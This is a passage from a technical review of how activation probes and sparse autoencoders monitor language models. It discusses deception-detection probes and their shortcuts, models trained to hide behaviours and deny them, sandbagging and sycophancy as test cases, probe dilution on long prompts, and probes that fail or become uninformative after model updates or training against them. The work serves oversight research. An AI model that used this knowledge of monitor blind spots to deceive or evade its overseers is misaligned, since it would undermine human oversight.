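| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes all do well on the original prompts but fall below chance when the true answer breaks an instruction. The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so the true answer is neither the compliant one nor the likely one. Its perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no characters like the ones in that test.

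Some of the difficulty in the "same prompt" test may come from its artificial text, since a model playing a flat-earther would not normally give the true answer. There are probably other shortcuts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

Testing a simple rule that ignores the activations can also reveal a shortcut that a probe might be using. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The dataset's standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A rule that checked only whether the reply denied knowledge scored 0.916, because 125 of the 139 lies were denials. A probe that scores 0.9 on this dataset might therefore be detecting little more than denials of knowledge.

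Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same sentence. At Llama's middle layer, directions built from the difference between deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions usually do. Another direction came from comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could. It separated the lies from the honest replies on two of four models, and narrowly on a third, so activations can contain information that the words do not.

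### When the labels are in doubt

These tests assume that researchers know which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a simple reflex. A model told to play a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what a model believes, in which case its false statement may be sincere.

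Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. They kept only responses where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the behavior. The probe based on honest and dishonest instructions had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these denials. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

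Each model had its own newly trained probe, so the drop did not come from using an outdated one. Training the model to lie was probably not the only cause, because the probe's balanced accuracy was still about 0.5 when a prompt produced one of the hidden behaviors in an ordinary model.

They also used a language model to check the labels in part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest answers. It disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but with this much disagreement, small differences between probes' scores are hard to interpret.

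### Finding directions that transfer

A probe can fail on a new dataset even though the activations contain the information it needs. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on examples from each of their ten evaluation datasets, and nine had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples from the same dataset. The difficulty is finding a suitable direction without examples from the new dataset.

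In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) treat this as a problem of choosing which parts of the activations a probe may use. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They first divided the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the top 100.

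To test whether a good subset existed, they started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the score on the new kind of deception. At each step they retrained the probe on the role-playing data, so labels from the new data influenced only the choice of components. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

They then tried to choose components without labels from the new data. A language model read the training examples at both ends of each component, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other settings. The researchers kept the 19 components that got the top rating twice.

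| AUROC (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider trading reports | Deliberate underperformance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading reports and 25% of it for deliberate underperformance. On a third dataset, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

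Selecting the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help, so the directions most useful on the training data often worked poorly on other data. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on the components to check that they represent what their descriptions suggest.

### Longer prompts and conversations

The inputs can also change in ways that have little to do with what the probe is meant to detect. The Gemini probes described earlier learned from short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues then tested them on very long prompts, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

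Harmless text swamps a simple average on prompts this long. An attention probe, which gives more weight to tokens it treats as relevant, has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its score is

Σ exp(rⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(rⱼ)

where sⱼ is the score of token j and rⱼ its relevance. Suppose 100 tokens have a relevance of 5 and the rest have 0. Each relevant token then has about 148 times the weight of any other. With 100 other tokens, the relevant ones have 99% of the total weight. With 900,000 others, they have under 2%.

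Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but can cause more false alarms. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independent of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger the probe 59% of the time.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that calculates an attention-weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Distant text can't dilute a relevant passage, and a single stray token usually matters less than it would if the probe took the highest token score.

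| Probe design | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks in conversations | False alarms on long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average score | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% |
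| Highest token scores, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% |
| Selected design | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% |

On long prompts, the selected design did almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, which took 22 times the resources to train. The choice of design also mattered much more than the random seed. The typical weighted error fell from 0.064 with the linear average to 0.025 with the best design, while choosing the best of 100 seeds usually reduced it by about 0.003.

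The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks in conversations with several turns, which the training data included. The linear probe with a moving average missed far fewer but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model asked to classify the same conversations, missed 13.5% of the attacks, so some attacks may be hard to recognize by any method.

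Kramár and colleagues chose their preferred design after comparing results on the test data, so its figures may be slightly optimistic, and they could not reliably distinguish its performance from that of the other leading designs. The failure of simple averaging is much clearer. That probe caught 86% of attacks in short prompts but fewer than 1% in long ones, so a team that tested it only on short prompts would have missed the problem.

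## Does a probe keep working after the model is updated?

Fine-tuning often makes a frozen probe less accurate, while quantization usually changes its accuracy very little. The fine-tuned model's activations mostly still contain the information the probe was trained to detect, and a refitted probe can recover it. An update can also multiply a probe's false alarms without lowering its AUROC, so a team that checks only the AUROC may miss the change.

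### How a frozen probe drifts

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve centered on +1 for harmful prompts and another centered on −1 for harmless ones. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the probe raises an alarm above 0. If we subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one, the result averages 2 with a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

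Now suppose fine-tuning rotates the difference between the two classes by 60 degrees. The classes are as far apart in activation space as before, but the frozen probe measures only the part of the gap along its direction, which is cos 60°, or half. The two averages move to +0.5 and −0.5, and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If the noise is the same in every direction, a probe refitted to the rotated difference still gets 0.92.

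Fine-tuning might instead add 1 to every score without rotating anything. The average becomes +2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than the same harmless prompts as before, so the AUROC doesn't change, but half of the harmless prompts now score above 0.

| Update | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe | False alarms at threshold 0 | Harmful prompts caught |
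| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 | 31% | 69% |
| Shift by +1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% | 98% |
| Shift by −1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores completely repairs a shift but not a rotation. After the 60-degree rotation, a threshold that brings false alarms back to 16% catches only 50% of harmful prompts. An update could also erase the information, and then even a refitted probe would do badly.

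### Which updates make probes stale

The most systematic test so far comes from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** is the prompt harmful?
- **Privacy:** does the text contain personal information?
- **Refusal:** is the prompt really unsafe, or does it only sound unsafe, like a question about how to kill a Python process?
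- **High stakes:** does the prompt describe a situation where a lot is at risk? Duan wrote these examples from templates.

Duan then froze the probes and applied twelve updates to the models. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA add-ons, trained on general instructions, safety and the removal of personal information. Three more merged those add-ons permanently into the weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA add-on for an already quantized model.

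With six layers and five seeds for each probe, the design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Gemma had no public version for three of the quantization methods, which left 2,520 cells. Duan set the criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUROC was at least 0.75 before the update. Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

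| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Operational failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
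| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

For any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of large drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan suggests this is because quantization is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which tends to preserve its activations, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

However, the cells are far from independent. LoRA and merged LoRA damaged almost exactly the same cells, which is expected because merging doesn't change what the add-on does. Each model therefore went through four different rounds of fine-tuning rather than seven. Duan did retrain the safety add-on with other seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024.

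The damage also varied a great deal between tasks.

| Probe | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

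These figures include quantization, which did almost no harm. The privacy probes had large drops in more than 80% of the fine-tuning cells. Duan offers two possible reasons. First, personal details such as a phone number are a fine-grained property of the text, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one like harmfulness. Second, one of the add-ons taught the models to handle personal information differently. But the safety add-on did little damage to the refusal probes, so training a model on a subject does not always damage the probe for that subject.

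Part of the contrast comes from the choice of metric. AUROC changes slowly near 1, so a strong probe can lose a lot of separation between the classes before its AUROC falls by 0.05. If the scores are normally distributed, the refusal probe would have to lose about 35% of the distance between the classes to count as having a large drop, while the privacy probe would have to lose only about 19%. The probes rank differently on recall at a 1% false-positive rate, where the high-stakes probes lose the most.

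Duan acknowledges that two small models can't show how general the results are. The high-stakes task is artificial, but excluding it slightly sharpens the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning, with large drops in 2.5% of quantization cells and 48–59% of fine-tuning cells.

### Probes that survive

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports much better results from larger updates. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using XSTest, the collection of unsafe and unsafe-sounding prompts that Duan used for refusal. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027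 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on a second set of prompts not used to train the probes.

The activations had clearly moved, since the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the worked example, a rotation by θ leaves cos θ of the separation between the classes, which would be 82–86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88–98% of the separation, probably because some of the movement was at right angles to their weights. A 12% loss is also hard to see in the AUROC, because it would only lower 0.92 to about 0.89.

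After a model is updated, an old probe can match its original score and still do worse than a probe trained on the updated model. The reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B separated the prompts more clearly than its base did, so a new probe scored 0.930 on it, while the old probe scored 0.897. Across all eight successors, training a new probe would have raised the score by 0.006 to 0.033.

The choice of prompts could explain why Tsatsos found so little damage, because Duan's refusal probes were also the most stable. A third study makes this explanation less likely. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) repeated part of Duan's experiment with XSTest and two Qwen2.5 models. Quantization lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by at most 0.036, but training the models to refuse, with only 256 or 512 examples, lowered it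 by 0.048 to 0.098. Doubling the number of examples did not consistently increase the damage. On the 7B model, the average drop from LoRA was 0.081 with 256 examples and 0.051 with 512.

The choice of layer may matter more. Tsatsos selected the layer that worked best on the training prompts, usually a middle or later one, while the other two studies averaged over six fixed layers, including early ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. For now, neither the size of an update nor the subject of the probe reliably predicts how much accuracy the probe will lose.

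Whether a probe keeps working also depends on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model still in training will answer correctly. One design, trained at step 200,000, kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until training ended. Another design's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions of the model.

### When the ranking holds and the threshold fails

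Shifts like the one in the worked example happen in real updates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 such tests, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

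If scores on harmless inputs follow a bell curve, their average has to increase by only about 1.3 standard deviations to raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

In the first phase of the study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests. In the second, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in one. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the results don't show which mattered. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training, safety fine-tuning changed the rate more than general fine-tuning.

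Shire and Kim also developed a check that needs no labeled harmful prompts. A developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and estimates the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of their scores. Across all the layers tested in the first phase, this check flagged 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUROC, and correctly passed 90% of the other cases. A general statistical test for any change in the scores also flagged most of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, but it passed only 54% of the others.

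The simplest repair is to set the threshold again on the same stored prompts. In the first phase, this brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests. But the stored prompts have to resemble the traffic. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the second set, even though the model had not been updated.

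Tsatsos's probes also became less selective at a fixed threshold, even though their AUROC stayed steady. Of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, they flagged 29–42% on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

Rewarding a model for low probe scores can make the probe uninformative. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of maintaining a harmfulness probe during such training. A frozen probe stays fixed, an updated probe continues learning from its current weights after each change to the model, and a retrained probe starts from scratch each time.

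The frozen probe failed because its average score fell for both harmful and harmless responses, until the harmful ones dropped below the threshold and the probe stopped flagging them. A new linear probe could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 on one model and 0.90 on the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

The updated and retrained probes behaved much alike, so fitting the probe to current activations mattered more than whether it kept its earlier weights. Both rotated by up to about 90 degrees. That angle may overstate how far the model's representation moved because, as Tsatsos points out, two fitted probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree.

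Refitting also worked in Duan's study, where new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 cells. This is the main evidence that ordinary fine-tuning moves the information without destroying it.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A developer with dozens of probes at several layers might not have time to test them all after every update. Duan therefore trained a model to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These include the type of update, the probe's task and layer, its original AUROC, the size of its weights, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations.

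Duan compared the predictions with those of lookup tables, which predict the average loss in similar past cases. One table, for example, gives the average for each combination of update, layer and task. Duan left out one group of cells at a time, trained on the rest and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUROC.

| Group left out | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor |
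| --- | --- | --- |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan decided in advance that an improvement of 0.05 would count as a success. The predictor reached that threshold in every row except the last, which tested it on a model it had not learned from. That is the row that matters to a developer with a new model. The study included only two models, so the predictor had to learn from one and predict for the other.

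Most of the predictive power came from the type of update, task, layer and model, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669 in ordinary cross-validation. Adding the other predictors raised it to 0.703. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to test first, not to replace testing.

### Realigning the activations

Developers can also repair a probe without labels by translating the new activations back into the old ones. They run the same texts through both versions of the model, which gives pairs of activations h (old) and h′ (new), and fit a matrix A so that Ah′ is as close as possible to h. The frozen probe then reads the translated activation:

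score = w·(Ah′) + b

In the worked example, A would rotate the activations back by 60 degrees, and the AUROC would return to 0.92. The texts need no labels because the fit uses only the activations, and one matrix can work for every probe at the same layer.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells covering three of the updates. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal. As controls, Duan used random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of texts, and both made the probes much worse.

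A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70, which is lenient for a probe that started at 0.95. Typical results were much better. After the best label-free repair, the privacy probes scored 0.853–0.861 (0.855 before the update) and the harmfulness probes scored 0.954–0.958 (0.951 before).

Realignment is less dependable for the threshold. Shire and Kim tested two ways of fitting A, each in 27 tests. An unrestricted linear fit left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27. Orthogonal Procrustes, which allows only rotations and reflections, did so in 13. Both methods preserved the AUROC, which had hardly changed before realignment. Shire and Kim also describe a study of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which realignment recovered much of what refitting would have, but sometimes left a probe worse than the unchanged one.

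The method also requires activations from both versions of the model on the same texts, so the developer must keep the old model or save its activations before replacing it. Anyone who still has the probe's labeled training texts could instead refit the probe on the new model's activations.

### Measuring from anchors

Bakker and Louizos tried to build probes that need less repair. They describe an activation by its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. For an activation h and the activation aᵢ of anchor i, the probe receives

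rᵢ = arccos( h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖) )

With 300 anchors, the probe takes 300 angles as input instead of the original activation. If the anchors lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a prompt lies at (1, 1), the angle between the prompt and each anchor is 45 degrees. If a new model rotated all three vectors by 60 degrees, both angles would stay the same, so the probe's score wouldn't change. Shifting all three vectors does change the angles, because they are measured from the origin.

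A local anchored probe uses activations from one layer, while a global one uses activations from several layers joined into a single vector. The table shows the average change in AUROC for some of the updates to the Qwen2.5 models. The figures for standard and local probes are averaged over six layers.

| Model and update | Standard probe | Global anchors | Local anchors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
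| 3B, 4-bit quantization | −0.036 | −0.003 | −0.026 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.033 | −0.071 |
| 7B, 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| 7B, LoRA, 256 examples | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.058 | −0.012 | −0.075 |

Global anchors reduced the loss in every round of fine-tuning. Local anchors helped on the smaller model but made staleness worse on the larger one.

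The rotation argument can't explain why the global probes succeeded, because in these tests the anchors kept their activations from the original model. If an update rotated only the new prompts' activations, their angles to the old anchors would change. Bakker and Louizos also tried running the anchors through the updated model. With local anchors on the 7B model, this cut the loss caused by LoRA with 256 examples from 0.130 to 0.067. With global anchors on the 3B model, it increased the loss caused by LoRA with 512 examples from 0.036 to 0.065.

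The advantage may therefore come mainly from combining six layers, so that a large change in one matters less. The standard probes each read a single layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the anchors from that of the extra layers. A standard probe trained on all six layers together would be a better control.

### Moving a probe to a different model

When a developer replaces a model with an unrelated one, a standard probe becomes useless, even if the two models' activation vectors have the same length. Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes for trivia questions between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activation vectors both contain 4,096 numbers, and the probes did no better than guessing.

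Unrelated models can be given a common set of coordinates because every model can process the same 300 anchor texts. The researchers chose which model's probe to transfer by testing each candidate on the other models for which they had labels. The results varied by task.

| What the probe predicts | Probe trained on the model itself | Transferred probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.962 | 0.962 |
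| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Whether a math solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same, on GPT-OSS-20B | 0.787 | 0.524 |

The first four rows are averages over several models. Most of the TruthfulQA loss came from Llama 3.2 3B, where every transferred probe performed close to chance although the model's own probe worked well. That model also gave the fewest correct answers, and in general transfer was worse for models that were bad at the task. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, trivia probes transferred well and only the math probes failed. It is the only model in the math tests that sends each token through a selection of specialized subnetworks, but it differs from the others in many ways, and Bakker and Louizos don't claim to know the cause.

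In both failures, the information was still in the new model, but the transferred probe could not read it. Without labels from the new model, a developer would have no direct way to notice the failure. The losses were also larger at a fixed false-positive rate. At a rate of 10%, the share of correct math solutions that the probe identified fell from 49% to 39%.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, got better results by translating directly between models. They ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and fitted a Procrustes map to the pairs of activations. Across 30 pairings of six models and four tasks, their transferred probes had a typical AUROC 0.108 higher than global anchored probes when both used logistic regression. The margin was 0.190 for a simpler probe whose direction is the difference between the two class averages.

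More flexible maps matched the activations from the 600 sentences more closely than Procrustes did, but they produced worse probes because they distorted the directions the probes depended on. A developer therefore has to test the probe itself rather than judge a realignment by how well it reproduces the old activations.

Transfer worked best for properties of the prompt, such as whether it is unsafe. It worked less well for sycophancy, where the label was whether the model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of the logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so a label that was right for one model could be wrong for another.

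### Testing again after an update

The same problem can arise when a model gets an ordinary update. All four of Duan's tasks concern the text of the prompt, so the old labels stay correct when the model changes. Refitting a probe that predicts whether a model is lying would require collecting and labeling new responses, because the updated model may lie in different places. Duan's high recovery rate after refitting may therefore not carry over to deception probes. In a small test on 12 cells, probes that read the model's responses also lost more than those that read prompts (0.082 compared with 0.030).

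Duan recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning, however light, and making quick checks after quantization. Together with the threshold results, this suggests the following order:

1. Run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and compare the false-alarm rate with its target.
2. Run stored labeled examples through it to measure the AUROC and recall, checking first that the labels still apply.
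3. If only the false-alarm rate has changed, reset the threshold.
4. If the AUROC has fallen, refit the probe. If the labeled texts are no longer available, try realignment.
5. After any refit or realignment, set the threshold again and repeat the tests.

Alpman and Altun also think refitting the probe is usually better when the labeled texts still exist, since it takes little effort. They see transfer as a fallback for when the texts have been deleted, or when privacy rules or a supplier's restrictions prevent their use.

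A refitted probe, however, can pick up a different property that fits the same labels, as Jayabahu found when refitting probes for different prompts. It therefore needs the same checks for shortcuts as the original. Jayabahu's advice to report the frozen probe's score alongside the refitted one also applies here.

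## Does a sparse autoencoder keep working after the model is updated?

A sparse autoencoder usually still reconstructs a model's activations fairly well after the model is fine-tuned or mildly quantized. But many of its latents can fire on different text than before, and the standard measures of reconstruction don't reveal this.

Training a new autoencoder for every version of a model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train one on the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and reuse it on chat or compressed versions. Reuse also makes the versions easier to compare, because two autoencoders trained from different random seeds would differ even if the model had not changed.

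Suppose a latent labeled "apologies" starts to fire in the chat model whenever someone asks for help with a crime. The autoencoder may still reconstruct the model's activations very well, since the model is about to apologize. But the label no longer describes when the latent fires, so an auditor who trusts it will misread the model.

### Reconstruction after chat training

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained one autoencoder on a middle layer of a base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then tried each on both. They put the reconstructions back into the model and measured its loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token badly. The main score was

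loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

where "zeros" means replacing the activations with zeros. For the base autoencoder on the chat version of Mistral 7B, this is (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85%.

| Autoencoder trained on | Model it reads | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Base | 98.71% | 0.681 | 95 |
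| Base | Chat | 98.85% | 0.609 | 126 |
| Chat | Chat | 99.01% | 0.692 | 101 |
| Chat | Base | 96.82% | 0.526 | 72 |

Loss recovered makes all four combinations look better than they are, because its baseline replaces activations with zeros, which damages the model so badly that any sensible reconstruction scores close to 100%. Explained variance shows the drop in reconstruction quality more clearly. Transfer was also worse in the other direction, from chat to base.

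There were two exceptions. The table leaves out the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. With those included, the base autoencoder explained only 32% of the variance in the chat model's activations. Fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens raised this to 65%, close to the 69% for the chat autoencoder, which was trained on 800 million. The other exception was the first Gemma 2B model, where transfer failed. The weights of its chat version were unusually different from those of its base version.

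Later results for other kinds of model are mixed. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), autoencoders trained on the base version of a diffusion language model transferred to the chat version at every tested layer except the deepest. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the original dictionary "effectively collapses" on the new activations after fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

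### When latents fire on different text

Kissane and colleagues measured reconstruction and sparsity but not whether individual latents kept their meaning. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the latents by training TopK autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applying them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only 2–3%. A drop in reconstruction quality may therefore be due more to the change in text than to the model update.

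They then ran identical text through both versions and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13–17% of the total. The autoencoder still captured part of the change, since its reconstruction of the chat activation was closer to the actual chat activation than the base activation was. But only 10–50% of the latents active in either version were active in both. If each version had 100 active latents, they would share between about 18 and 67.

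Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "repurposes" existing latents, by which they mean latents fire in new contexts or at new strengths. They did not relabel the latents, so their data don't show what share kept, changed or lost their meaning. They also measured overlap only on tokens where the activations differed substantially, so overlap is probably higher on ordinary text.

Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. For each version of the model, base and chat, they listed the 64 latents that fired most strongly on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five latents were on both lists. They combined the latents on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal, then separately removed each combination from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from nearly 100% to about 10% with the chat list, but only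 to about 70% with the base list.

This is good evidence that the chat model uses those directions to refuse. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning gave the latents a new role, because the requests were formatted differently for the two versions, and the format could also affect which latents fire.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that latents can change a lot even when activations seem to change little. After Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, the average cosine similarity between its old and new activations at layer 22 was 0.960, but the similarity between the old and new latent strengths was 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees. Because latents switch on and off at thresholds, a change of that size can replace many of the active ones.

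Some studies rely on latents keeping their meaning after the model is updated. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) used one autoencoder to compare a Qwen2.5 model before and after math training, assuming that each latent usually still represents a similar concept. In that comparison, 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change. That figure doesn't depend on the latents' labels, but any account of which concepts changed does.

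### Fine-tuning the autoencoder too

Training an autoencoder further can repair its reconstructions without making its latents as useful as before. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five generations on text that the previous generation had written. Matched controls trained on the same amount of real text. With each generation, frozen autoencoders got worse at reconstructing the models' activations, relative to the controls. In Gemma 2 2B, this decline was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19. Fine-tuning the autoencoders on each generation removed most of the gap.

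On Pythia-160M, however, probes that used only a few latents still did worse than on the control, while probes that used all the latents did about as well. The information was still there but had spread over more latents.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one latent's strength is x, which tracks flattery, and another's is y, which tracks formality. After fine-tuning, the two latents might instead have strengths

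u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The pair spans the same plane, so the reconstruction is equally good. A probe that reads both can recover flattery exactly, as (u + v)/√2, but neither latent tracks flattery alone. Gupte and colleagues analyze a simplified autoencoder that allows negative strengths, so their argument shows only that the problem can occur. Gemma had no consistent loss of this kind.

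The models also changed more than they would in most updates. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times that of the control. Each model had only one training run on each kind of text, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Damage that perplexity misses

Developers often accept a quantized model if its perplexity stays close to the original's. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether the latents also stay the same. Duan rounded each weight in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced levels at eight bits, 64 at six bits and 16 at four bits.

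Duan kept the autoencoder fixed and ran the same text through the original and rounded models. For each latent, Duan calculated the correlation between its strengths in the two models across all tokens. A latent "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5.

| Gemma 2 2B | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
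| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

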